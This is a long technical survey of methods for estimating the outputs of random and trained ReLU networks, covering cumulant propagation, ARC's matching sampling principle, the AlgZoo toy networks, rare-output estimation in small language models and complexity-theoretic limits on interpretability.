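Part of the accumulated error is the same in every network. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator*, by the participant pscamillo, reports that the second-order method overestimates the final averages by a nearly constant factor. Multiplying them all by about 0.992, a number no one has derived from the equations, cuts the squared error roughly threefold with almost no extra computation. The 0.8% overestimate is significant because plain sampling with the full Phase 1 budget is typically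 off by only 0.08% of an activation's typical size.

### What perfect moments would buy

Several participants measured how accurate the second-order method is when every layer receives the true means and covariances. Keenan Pepper's *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* reports a squared error of 0.81 millionths. In the estimator that trim_qewas built, using the true moments cut the squared error 31-fold, from 23 millionths to about 0.76. The two results are close to each other and to Henry's 1.16 millionths for a single step, although all three come from separate programs.

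Plain sampling would need about 52,000 runs to reach an error of 0.81, while the second-order calculation uses only as much compute as 512 runs. Propagation would therefore be far more efficient than sampling, even at 32 layers, if we could get sufficiently accurate moments with little compute. But the only known way to get them is to run an enormous number of inputs.

Adding higher cumulants at the last layer helps if the lower ones are accurate. When each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants were also used, trim_qewas estimated that the error fell about 160-fold in total. But the same per-neuron corrections improved the estimate by only about 2% when applied to the estimator's own means and covariances. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that another participant, using exact moments, found that the error was lowest at fourth order and rose beyond it. So adding more orders would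 not always help, even without accumulated error.

### Errors that cancel

Supplying the true variances made the estimate three times worse, because the chain's errors in the variances had been partly cancelling its errors in the means.

Correcting one estimate can make a neuron's predicted output less accurate. Suppose a pre-activation has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which gives an average ReLU output of 0.698. If the estimates are 0.45 and 1.1, the formula gives 0.700. The errors nearly cancel because the estimated mean is too low and the estimated standard deviation is too high. Correcting only the standard deviation changes the result to 0.664 and makes the error about 15 times larger.

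trim_qewas found the same thing in a differently tuned estimator, where true variances alone made the squared error 8.5 times larger. True covariances between different neurons improved it by only about 15%. The two participants disagree about the whole covariance matrix, which slightly helped in one program and hurt in the other. That is understandable if the result depends on which errors each program had been balancing.

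More careful corrections also fail because of the cancellation. Henry used the true third and fourth cumulants to derive a correction that cut a single layer's error in the mean by a factor of about 180, but applying it at every layer of the running chain raised the final squared error from 63 to 88.

The corrections work when they are fitted to the errors the chain actually makes. Henry starts with the first layer and chooses the correction that best matches the true moments. The chain then runs with that correction, and Henry fits the second layer's correction to the resulting estimates, continuing through all 32 layers with 16 coefficients in each. On 56 networks not used in the design, this reduced the squared error from 76 to 8.1.

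That is a large improvement, but not enough to make the method work at this depth. The corrections need cumulants from 4,096 sampled runs, so the estimator now depends on sampling. It used about 14% of the Phase 1 budget, and plain sampling with the same share would have had an error of about 4.8.

About half of the remaining error came from noise in those 4,096 runs. When Henry applied a filter that shrank noisy values, the final error nearly doubled. The filter removed 0.42 millionths of variance but added 6.6 millionths of squared bias, about 16 times as much. Random noise partly cancels over 32 layers, while even a small bias builds up if its direction is consistent. Many statistical methods accept a little bias to reduce noise, but over many layers this makes the final error larger.

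### Neurons that switch together

The methods also miss some of the joint behaviour of neurons. In the last layers of a deep random network, most neurons are either on for almost every input or off for almost every input. Both kinds are easy to handle because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. Neurons whose pre-activations are often close to zero are harder to handle.

*A technique census of Phase 1* reports that about 97.5% of the Gaussian approximation's error occurred at roughly 66 neurons whose means were within two standard deviations of the threshold. It also cites a team called SOX, which found that near-threshold neurons tend to cross zero together, and increasingly so with depth. If two such neurons are each on for half the inputs, both are on for a quarter of the inputs when they switch independently, but for half when they always switch together. A method that treats each neuron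 separately cannot distinguish these cases, although they have very different effects on a later neuron that adds the two outputs.

A covariance captures only part of the dependence between neurons once several of them switch at the same time. In Henry's measurements, the effective number of independent directions in which a layer's pre-activations vary fell from 128 in the first layer to 5.2 in the thirty-second. With 256 neurons driven by about five sources of variation, many have to move together, which may explain why they switch at the same time. This also weakens the usual reason for expecting a Gaussian, which is that each neuron adds up hundreds of nearly independent contributions.

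This explanation has less direct support than the one about errors in the means. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a measurement in which the important departures from a Gaussian appeared after the first layer and never grew. In the single-step test at layer 32, joint effects that the true means and covariances fail to capture can account for an error of only about 1 millionth.

Sampling makes its errors elsewhere. According to team SOX, always-on neurons accounted for 74.4% of sampling's squared error in the last layer, because their outputs vary most. The two methods can therefore complement each other. One way to combine them is a control variate. Suppose a sample gives an average X for the last layer and Y for an earlier layer, and we know the earlier layer's true average m from propagation. We then report

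X − β(Y − m),

where β measures how strongly errors in Y go with errors in X. If the sampled inputs happened to push Y too high, the formula takes the matching amount off X. Hyojun_kwon used layer 6 for this and reduced the error 2.39-fold on new networks. Going deeper makes Y a better guide to X but makes the estimate of m worse, so the best layer depends on how far propagation can be trusted.

### Compressing the fourth order

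In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, Cipo tries to improve propagation itself by separating each layer's update into two steps. The first works out how the distribution changes, and the second compresses the result to keep the calculation manageable. Wu and colleagues compress by dropping cumulants above order K, whereas Cipo keeps a small summary of the fourth-order ones.

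The full set of fourth cumulants at width 256 has more than four billion entries. Many of them can arise simply because the neurons' variances are uncertain. For example, a Gaussian whose variance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 has an overall variance of 1, but its fourth cumulant is 0.75 instead of zero, which is three times the variance of the variance. If a few shared influences make many neurons' variances rise and fall together, we can rebuild much of the fourth-order table from those influences. Cipo's method tracks up to four of them and rebuilds the fourth cumulants at each layer, using coefficients fitted on other random networks. It borrows the idea from cosmology, where a very large-scale fluctuation in density changes the statistics of everything inside it.

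*A technique census of Phase 1* reports results for 30 new networks with 32 layers. The squared error was 77% lower than with third-order propagation and 48% lower than with fourth-order propagation, with roughly 1/200 of the latter's computation. The error grew more slowly with depth, as about L²·²¹. The exponents for third- and fourth-order propagation were 2.69 and 4.13, close to the conjectured 3 and 4.

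Turning off the shared influences nearly tripled the error, so the improvement did not come only from the fitted coefficients. The method was still not competitive at 32 layers, where its error was about eight times that of an evenly spread sampler on the same networks. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* says "We do not do great with this submission". But an exponent of 2.21 is progress on the central problem, and it came from choosing better what to keep instead of adding another order.

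### Averaging over networks instead

*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (Nica and Ortmann, October 2026) reaches a similar description of the fourth cumulant from a different starting point. It fixes the inputs and averages over random weights, as the older theory of wide networks does.

For a fixed input and random Gaussian weights, each pre-activation in a layer is exactly Gaussian once we know the previous layer's activations. Its variance is proportional to the average square of those activations, which differs from network to network. Across networks, the pre-activation therefore follows a mixture of narrower and wider Gaussians, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

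For ReLU we can follow this through the layers. Nica and Ortmann scale the activation function to √2·max(z, 0), which keeps the average variance at 1. For a standard Gaussian z, the square of this output has mean 1 and variance 5. Averaging over n neurons leaves a variance of 5/n, so each layer multiplies the average squared variance by 1 + 5/n. After ℓ layers the fourth cumulant is

κ₄ = 3[(1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1].

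At width 100 this gives 0.31 after 2 layers, 0.65 after 4 and 1.43 after 8. The para-Gaussian approximation multiplies the standard bell curve by

1 + (κ₄/24)(x⁴ − 6x² + 3),

which lowers the shoulders and raises the centre and tails. In simulations at width 100, it matched the distribution of a single neuron better than the plain bell curve did.

Nica and Ortmann prove that for a fixed number of layers, the error shrinks as 1/n for the Gaussian approximation and as 1/n² for the para-Gaussian one. They measure error as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The result also holds for several neurons and several inputs at once. They use a recursion to estimate the fourth cumulants needed for deeper layers.

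The theory helps explain why the ratio of depth to width matters so much, though it can't estimate the averages for a particular network. The factor (1 + 5/n)^ℓ is close to e^(5ℓ/n), so the departure from a Gaussian depends almost entirely on ℓ/n. A network with 4 layers of 256 neurons has the same ratio as one with 16 layers of 1,024, and κ₄ is about 0.24 for both. For the Phase 1 networks it is 2.6.

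The correction also fails in networks deep enough for κ₄ to exceed 4, because the formula then gives negative probabilities near x = ±1.7. At width 256, this happens at 44 layers or more. The proved error rates don't rule this out, because they apply to a fixed depth as the width grows.

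## Do the methods carry over from random to trained networks?

The cumulant algorithm of Wu and colleagues beats sampling on wide networks with a few layers of random weights. Nobody has shown the same for trained networks in general. Training removes the independence that keeps the terms the algorithm neglects small, and attempts to compensate have so far worked only on tiny networks.

### What training does to the weights

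Gradient descent changes the weight from neuron j to neuron i by an amount proportional to hⱼδᵢ, where hⱼ is the output of neuron j and δᵢ measures how the network's error changes with neuron i. At width 256, one training example therefore changes the 65,536 weights between two layers using only 512 numbers. After many steps, weights that were drawn independently become dependent on one another and on the data.

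The algorithm relies on cancellation between weights with random signs. With random signs, summing n independent inputs shrinks the third cumulant by a factor of about n, or 256 at width 256. If training has made all the weights positive, nothing cancels and the factor is only √n, or 16.

An algorithm that tracks third cumulants can handle that, but it's harder to handle a high-order cumulant that matters when the lower ones look normal. ARC expects this to happen in trained networks, where a few specific high-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important than the low-order ones its algorithm tracks.

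A small network shows how much can depend on one of them. Take nine inputs, x₁ to x₉, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let p be 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. As a function of the inputs' sum, p is a zigzag, so nine ReLU neurons can compute it. The output is

1,024 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉ + p − 9).

The output is zero unless all nine inputs are 1, in which case p is also 1 and the output is 1,024. This happens for one of the 512 input combinations, so the average output is 2. If p is replaced with 1 − p, the tenth value is 0 when all nine inputs are 1, so the output is always zero.

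In both networks, any nine of the ten values behave exactly like independent coin flips. The two networks therefore have identical cumulants up to the ninth order, and a method that tracks only those must give both the same estimate. If the method treats all ten values as independent, it estimates 1, which is wrong for both. Sampling can distinguish the networks, because in 5,000 runs we would see the large output about ten times in one and never in the other.

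Tracking every tenth-order cumulant is infeasible, since a layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten. But only one group matters here, and ten numbers are enough to identify it. For trained networks, ARC plans to give the estimator hints of this kind, which it calls advice.

### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), ARC conjectured that good enough advice always exists. According to its matching sampling principle, every network architecture has an estimator that takes a network's weights, some advice and a tolerance ε. For any weights, there is advice no longer than a fixed multiple of the list of weights that lets the estimator meet three conditions:

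- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its average squared error is at most ε² times the average variance of a single run, which is what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

The averages are taken over randomly chosen questions about the network, so the advice can't just contain the answer to one question. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

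ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes n yes/no inputs, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. A sampler would estimate 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it does not assume that the other inputs behave like the ones it has checked. If the network does output 1 for every input, the estimator can reach that answer only with advice that explains why.

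Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. ARC imagines a harmful output that requires three conditions, each true for one input in a million. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can estimate their probabilities separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the harmful output directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

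The principle is limited to matching sampling because some networks have little structure to use. Suppose a network's output depends on only ten yes/no inputs, with no discernible pattern across the 1,024 possible cases. With time for 512 runs, a mechanistic estimator can check half the cases and assume the rest split evenly between 0 and 1. Its squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, and the network has no further structure that could reduce it.

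Advice is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". In this version, an explaining algorithm follows the training run and builds the advice with about as much computation as the training itself. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, where random networks are the base case and the inductive step is to update the advice after each training step.

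Explaining a trained network may require observing its training. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) points out that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a trained network's weights could be equally uninformative, researchers would have to record its structure as it forms.

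ARC doesn't yet know what the advice should look like. One idea is to describe a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw, so that the methods for random networks apply again. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network might first run its own weights through a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The useful structure could then be in the function's output instead of in the weights.

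The evidence for the principle is modest. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes it as mainly examples where the principle appears to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning. The examples are mostly random problems, which need no advice. According to the ARC post, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice. Its author considers good toy examples essential and would treat continued failure to find them as a serious warning.

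### One trained layer

The closest ARC has come to a trained network in this programme is a network with one very wide hidden layer. Its first-layer weights are random, and gradient descent trains only the second layer. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for this network, because the second layer's weights could make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones.

ARC instead approximates the final pre-activation by a polynomial in the inputs and computes the polynomial's cumulants from its coefficients. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian input and the polynomial is ax + b(x² − 1), the variance is a² + 2b² and the third cumulant is 6a²b + 8b³. With many inputs and high degrees, each cumulant becomes an infinite sum of similar products of coefficients.

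The coefficients are the advice, and they fit as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside gradient descent. The unsolved part is adding up the products fast enough. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input. For a layer that is large but not huge, ARC reported substantial partial progress in November 2025, without a published result.

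ARC calls this a fairly narrow setting and thinks the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. The hidden layer's weights also stay random, and because there is only one such layer, the setting leaves out depth.

### A stronger conjecture fails

Because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, nobody can prove or refute the matching sampling principle as it stands. ARC spent about six months on a stronger conjecture that might have provided a formal substitute. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this conjecture is very likely false.

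ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose squared errors, added up as its budget grows, have a finite total. Sampling has a relative squared error of 1/N after N runs, so its total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but slowly, reaching 14.4 after a million terms and 28.2 after a trillion. The mechanistic estimator's error would have to shrink faster than sampling's, but only by roughly a logarithmic factor.

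That small advantage would have been useful because it is a purely formal property. ARC could have asked AI systems to search for estimators that beat sampling in this sense without explaining what "mechanistic" means.

Hilton and colleagues found estimators with a finite total for three problems. The first is the fraction of yes/no assignments that satisfy a random list of conditions, where each condition requires at least one of k variables to have a given value. The second is the value of a random tensor network, a large sum of products of entries from random tables. The third is the covariance of the output of a chain of linear maps. This last result holds for any choice of maps, so it covers trained weights, but only in deep linear networks.

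An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample in a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, and ARC verified it in the proof checker Lean. In the counterexample, an input's state passes through a long series of random maps, and the output depends on the final state. The proof counts how many values an estimator has to look up. Extending it to computing time may require assuming that certain problems are hard, so the main conjecture is "very likely" false but not yet disproved.

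ARC is confident that the counterexample reveals a fundamental obstacle, not just a loophole. The counterexample doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, because an estimator can match sampling without beating it by a logarithmic factor. Hilton and colleagues say it only slightly lowers their confidence in the principle. That seems reasonable, but the principle is now further from a testable formal statement.

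The formal substitute was also flawed because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which are not mechanistic, often beat random sampling in the same way. Hilton and colleagues now think that spending roughly one person-year on the conjecture was a strategic mistake, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling it.

### AlgZoo: from 10 to 432 parameters

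ARC also studies trained networks small enough to analyze by hand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) introduced a collection of these networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a list of hidden values h:

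h_new = ReLU(W_h·h + W_x·x).

After the network reads the last number, an output matrix turns h into a score for each position. Each time step acts as a layer, so a network that reads ten numbers is a ten-layer ReLU network whose layers share the same weights and each receive one new input. A network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers has d² + d + nd parameters.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers read (layers) | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's best mechanistic estimate |
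|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Does not match sampling |

ARC explains the smallest network using the network's linear pieces. With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller one, so only the difference between the two scores matters. It should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. The network has no biases, so its linear regions are wedges that meet at the origin. In every wedge, the difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive.

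In four of the six wedges, the sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right sign. In the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a line that is very slightly tilted from the correct one, by about 1/4,096 of a radian. It errs only between these two lines, once on each side of the origin. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is

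2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π, or about 1 in 13,000.

The calculated rate agrees closely with the measured rate. The calculation takes only a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

The analysis also shows how to build a network that makes no errors. If W_x is (1, −1) and W_h has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the hidden values after two steps are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Subtracting the second from the first gives x₁ − x₀, whose sign is the correct answer.

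*AlgZoo* also uses a stricter standard called surprise accounting, which measures in bits the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. For the smallest network, ARC checked 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights and four comparisons between coefficients, at one bit each. In each of the last two wedges, the coefficients are nearly equal, which adds 11 bits per wedge, equivalent to a 1 in 2,048 chance. The total is 40 bits. An explanation counts as complete if its total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, also measured in bits. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

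Checking every wedge would not count as an explanation of a much deeper network. The number of regions could grow exponentially with the number of steps, and each region would add surprise. The total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, and training cannot have applied more bits of selection than that. The growth in regions would also make the method slower than sampling.

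That problem already begins at three steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. ARC considers this network more or less fully understood, but is less confident about it than about the smallest one. The analysis again led to a better hand-built version, which is 99.99% accurate.

With 16 neurons and ten steps, ARC had to look for the jobs of individual neurons. Two of them, here called u and v, approximately follow

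u_new = ReLU(u + v) and v_new = ReLU(x − u − v).

If the inputs are 0.5, 2 and 1, then u is 0, 0.5 and 2, while v is 0.5, 1.5 and 0. Their sum is the largest number so far, which is 0.5, then 2, then 2. Other neurons compute the largest number with one earlier number left out. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. Using ten features of this kind, ARC built a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate.

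The trained network has only 16 hidden neurons and doesn't simply copy that design. ARC identified the roles of five of them, but most of the other 11 have many strong connections and no clear counterpart in the hand-built version. The five descriptions are approximate, and their errors are more significant for more complex neurons. ARC could not turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, and says matching sampling here would be a major research breakthrough.

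Outside researchers have made some progress with local linear maps. In a comment on the post, Martin Keane described recording which neurons were on at each step and combining the steps into one linear map. When the largest number came before the second largest, each gap between them had its own pattern of neurons that were off. Hilton replied that estimating the accuracy would require deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Later in 2026, Hilton called the progress on these models over the previous six months fairly marginal.

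A contest like the one ARC ran on random networks would also be hard to organise for trained ones. Hilton notes that contestants could train many networks in advance and fit a formula that predicts the average output from the weights. Such a formula might win without explaining the networks.

### Rare outputs of small language models

The application ARC cares about most is estimating the probabilities of rare outputs, and this has been tested on trained transformers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and kind of input, and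 found values between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always estimate zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a model produces the target exactly when a certain word appears, and the word appears in one input in a million. We can put the word in half of the inputs and count each success as two millionths. The average is still one in a million, but a few dozen runs are enough to estimate it.

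The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values. The better one splits the final activation from each of 65,536 runs into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score.

Importance sampling worked best, followed by recombination. The bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Among the importance-sampling methods, one that treats each input token's effect as separate and linear did better on the smaller models, while one that allows for interactions between tokens did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions.

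Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of the probability of that hash. Extrapolation doesn't require a triggering input, so ARC still hopes to improve it.

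But recombination treats uncorrelated values as independent, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the two parts are equally likely to be (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) or (0, −3). They are uncorrelated and their sum never exceeds 3, yet recombining them gives a sum of 6 in one case out of 16. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that recombination systematically overestimates probabilities on these models, most of all for the rarest events. For those events, the importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned zero.

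Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities to choose the correction. Parulekar and Liu objected that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They scored the raw estimates and introduced a method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. If a tenth of activations pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the next, and so on for six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million. At each stage, the method generates new activations from a distribution fitted to real ones.

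In tuning, using a Gaussian for that distribution typically gave about five times the loss of using one with heavier tails. Even with heavy tails, the method sometimes gave estimates far too low because the fitted distribution didn't match the real one. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it still beat the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate.

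These methods all run the whole model and analyse its inputs or its last activations, rather than following a distribution through the layers. They therefore avoid the build-up of errors that makes cumulant methods fail in deep networks. But they depend on samples, and none of these studies tested them on a model with more than four layers.

### Complete or partial explanations

Some researchers think that complete explanations are the wrong goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems in current models. The team measures success on proxy tasks, which are test problems that stand in for the real goal, and tries simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that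 the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, and that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

The slow progress on AlgZoo supports that view. If specialists cannot explain a network with 432 parameters, a complete explanation of one with billions looks very far away. But researchers have already used partial explanations of large models to make correct predictions, such as that a model's output would switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento" when they replaced one set of features with another.

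*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding, partly on the ground that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Hilton starts from the same difficulty the pragmatists point to, and argues that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should first be able to explain networks with a few hundred parameters easily.

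Unlike most of the field, ARC also doesn't need people to understand its explanations, as long as an algorithm can use them to estimate how the network behaves. Hilton therefore calls the approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. Hilton expects that even partial success could have practical uses, such as estimating the probability of rare failures.

How complete an explanation has to be depends on the question. Suppose we understood that the output of the network with nine yes/no inputs is zero unless all the inputs are 1, but knew nothing about p. We would predict the output correctly for 511 of the 512 input combinations. We still couldn't tell whether the average output was 0 or 2, because that depends entirely on the remaining combination.

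## Are there proved limits on explaining deep networks?

There are proved limits, but most of them concern the worst case over all possible networks, and many already apply to networks with one or two hidden layers.

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the case, such as n² or n³. The best-known problem thought to be intractable is satisfiability (SAT), which is deciding whether a list of conditions on yes/no variables can all hold at once. A proposed solution is quick to check, which puts SAT in the class NP. SAT is also NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. To show that another problem is hard, we translate SAT into it. This result applies to the worst case, so an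 algorithm may still be fast on most cases that come up in practice.

### A logic puzzle in two layers

Stargalla and colleagues translate SAT into a question about linear regions. Take two variables and two conditions, "not x₁" and "x₁ or x₂". The neuron ReLU(x₁) outputs 1 if the condition "not x₁" fails and 0 if it holds. ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) does the same for "x₁ or x₂". A neuron in the second layer subtracts both from a small number:

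ReLU(1/3 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂))

| x₁, x₂ | "not x₁" fails | "x₁ or x₂" fails | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is positive only for the assignment that solves the puzzle. But the network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, where its output can be positive even if the puzzle has no solution. For example, the four conditions "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" can't all hold, but at x₁ = x₂ = ½ all four of their neurons output 0, so the network outputs 1/3.

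Stargalla and colleagues fix this with a penalty equal to the sum of the variables' distances from the nearer of 0 and 1, which takes four more first-layer neurons per variable. At (½, ½) the penalty is 1, and the output drops to zero. If the conditions contradict one another, the network outputs zero everywhere and has a single linear region. Otherwise it has a small bump around each solution. A fast way to tell whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one linear region would therefore also solve SAT quickly. The network for a puzzle with 100 variables and 400 conditions needs only 801 neurons, although the puzzle has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments.

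### Where hardness begins

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves similar results for explanations of single decisions. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) does so for circuits, which are small groups of neurons that reproduce a network's output on their own.

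| Question about a ReLU network | Difficulty | Hidden layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly how many linear regions does it have? | #P-hard | 1 |
| Do at most k of the inputs fix this output? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general | Already hard with 1 |
| Does it have more than one linear region? | NP-complete | 2 |
| Does it compute the same function as another network? | coNP-complete | 2 |
| Do at most k neurons give the same output on this input? | NP-complete | 2 |
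| How many linear regions does it have, to within a factor of 2ⁿ for n inputs? | NP-hard | 3 |

#P is the class of problems that count solutions, and coNP contains problems for which a "no" is quick to confirm. "Complete" means that a problem belongs to a class and is as hard as anything in it. The results on regions for two or more layers use definitions based on the function that the network computes. If each activation pattern counts as a region, it is trivial to tell whether there is more than one.

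The fourth row matters most for faithfulness. With one hidden layer, a fast algorithm can confirm that two networks agree on every input by checking only whether the bends along each boundary cancel. With two hidden layers, a disagreement is still easy to confirm once someone finds it, but there is no known fast way to show that none exists. So even the simplest test of an explanation, whether it gives the same outputs as the network, can be intractable if it has to cover every input.

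Barceló and colleagues ask whether a few of a network's inputs are enough to guarantee its decision. Suppose a network with 40 yes/no inputs rejects a loan application. The question is whether five of the applicant's answers would have led to rejection whatever the other 35 were. There are 658,008 ways to choose five inputs, and each leaves about 34 billion combinations of the others to check. Problems of this kind, which ask whether some choice works against every possible reply, form the class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder than NP. For a linear classifier, the question is easy to answer by ranking the inputs by how strongly they favour the decision and checking whether the top five are enough.

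This question is hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Yes/no inputs cannot take the value ½, so a simple threshold on the output can replace the second layer of the puzzle network. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) recounts that finding the smallest set is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which people often regard as transparent. Asking only that the chosen inputs fix the output with high probability does not help in general, because that version is at least as hard for classifiers that check a list of conditions like the one in the puzzle.

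For circuits, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the same few neurons have to reproduce the output on every input. Adolfi and colleagues also found that it is tractable to find a circuit that reproduces the output on one input and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes that output. We can put the neurons in any order and use binary search to find a point where switching off one more neuron from the front changes the output. The neurons still on just before that point form the circuit. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs of the network. This circuit may be far larger than the smallest one.

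### Does depth itself make a question harder?

Hardness results that already apply to networks with one or two hidden layers can't explain why a method works on shallow networks and fails on deep ones. Barceló and colleagues faced this problem because all their hardness results hold for a small, fixed number of layers. They needed a finer scale to separate shallow networks from deep ones.

They asked instead whether changing at most k inputs can reverse the network's decision. Trying every set of k inputs out of n takes roughly nᵏ steps. For some problems, the exponent of n doesn't have to grow with k. An algorithm might take 2ᵏ × n steps, which for n = 1,000 and k = 10 is about a million rather than 10³⁰. Parameterized complexity theory sorts problems by how far they are from having such an algorithm, using a hierarchy of classes based on logical circuits of increasing depth.

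Barceló and colleagues proved that, for every t ≥ 1, the question is strictly easier for networks with 3t + 3 layers than for networks with 9t + 27 layers, counting the output layer. With t = 1, that compares 6 layers with 36. The theorem is a rare proved link between depth itself and the difficulty of explanation, but it assumes that every step of the ladder is harder than the one below, which nobody has proved. It also limits the number of digits in each weight, and it doesn't show whether 7 layers are harder than 6.

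### Bounds that hold for every input

We can give guarantees about a network without solving these problems exactly, as long as we accept some slack. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation z lies somewhere between −1 and 2, so we don't know whether the neuron is on. Its output is then at least 0, at least z, and at most

(2/3)(z + 1),

the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. These three lines enclose the ReLU in a triangle. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.67.

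The slack does no harm to a single neuron, whose smallest and largest outputs are still exactly right. It starts to matter when several neurons share an input. Let x lie between −1 and 2, and let the first layer compute

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1),

a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. At x = 1, the triangles allow the first neuron to output 1.33 while the second outputs 0, which gives a total of 1.33. At x = 0, they allow outputs of 0 and 0.33, for a total of −0.67. The certified range, −0.67 to 1.33, is therefore twice as wide as the true one.

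Now feed the result into the tent map from the sawtooth network, which turns values between 0 and 1 into values between 0 and 1. Its neurons inherit the certified range instead of the true one, so their triangles are larger than necessary. Repeating the calculation with more copies of the map gives:

| Hidden layers | True range | Certified range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.67 to 1.33 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | −1.11 to 1.56 |
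| 5 | 0 to 1 | −3.9 to 3.0 |
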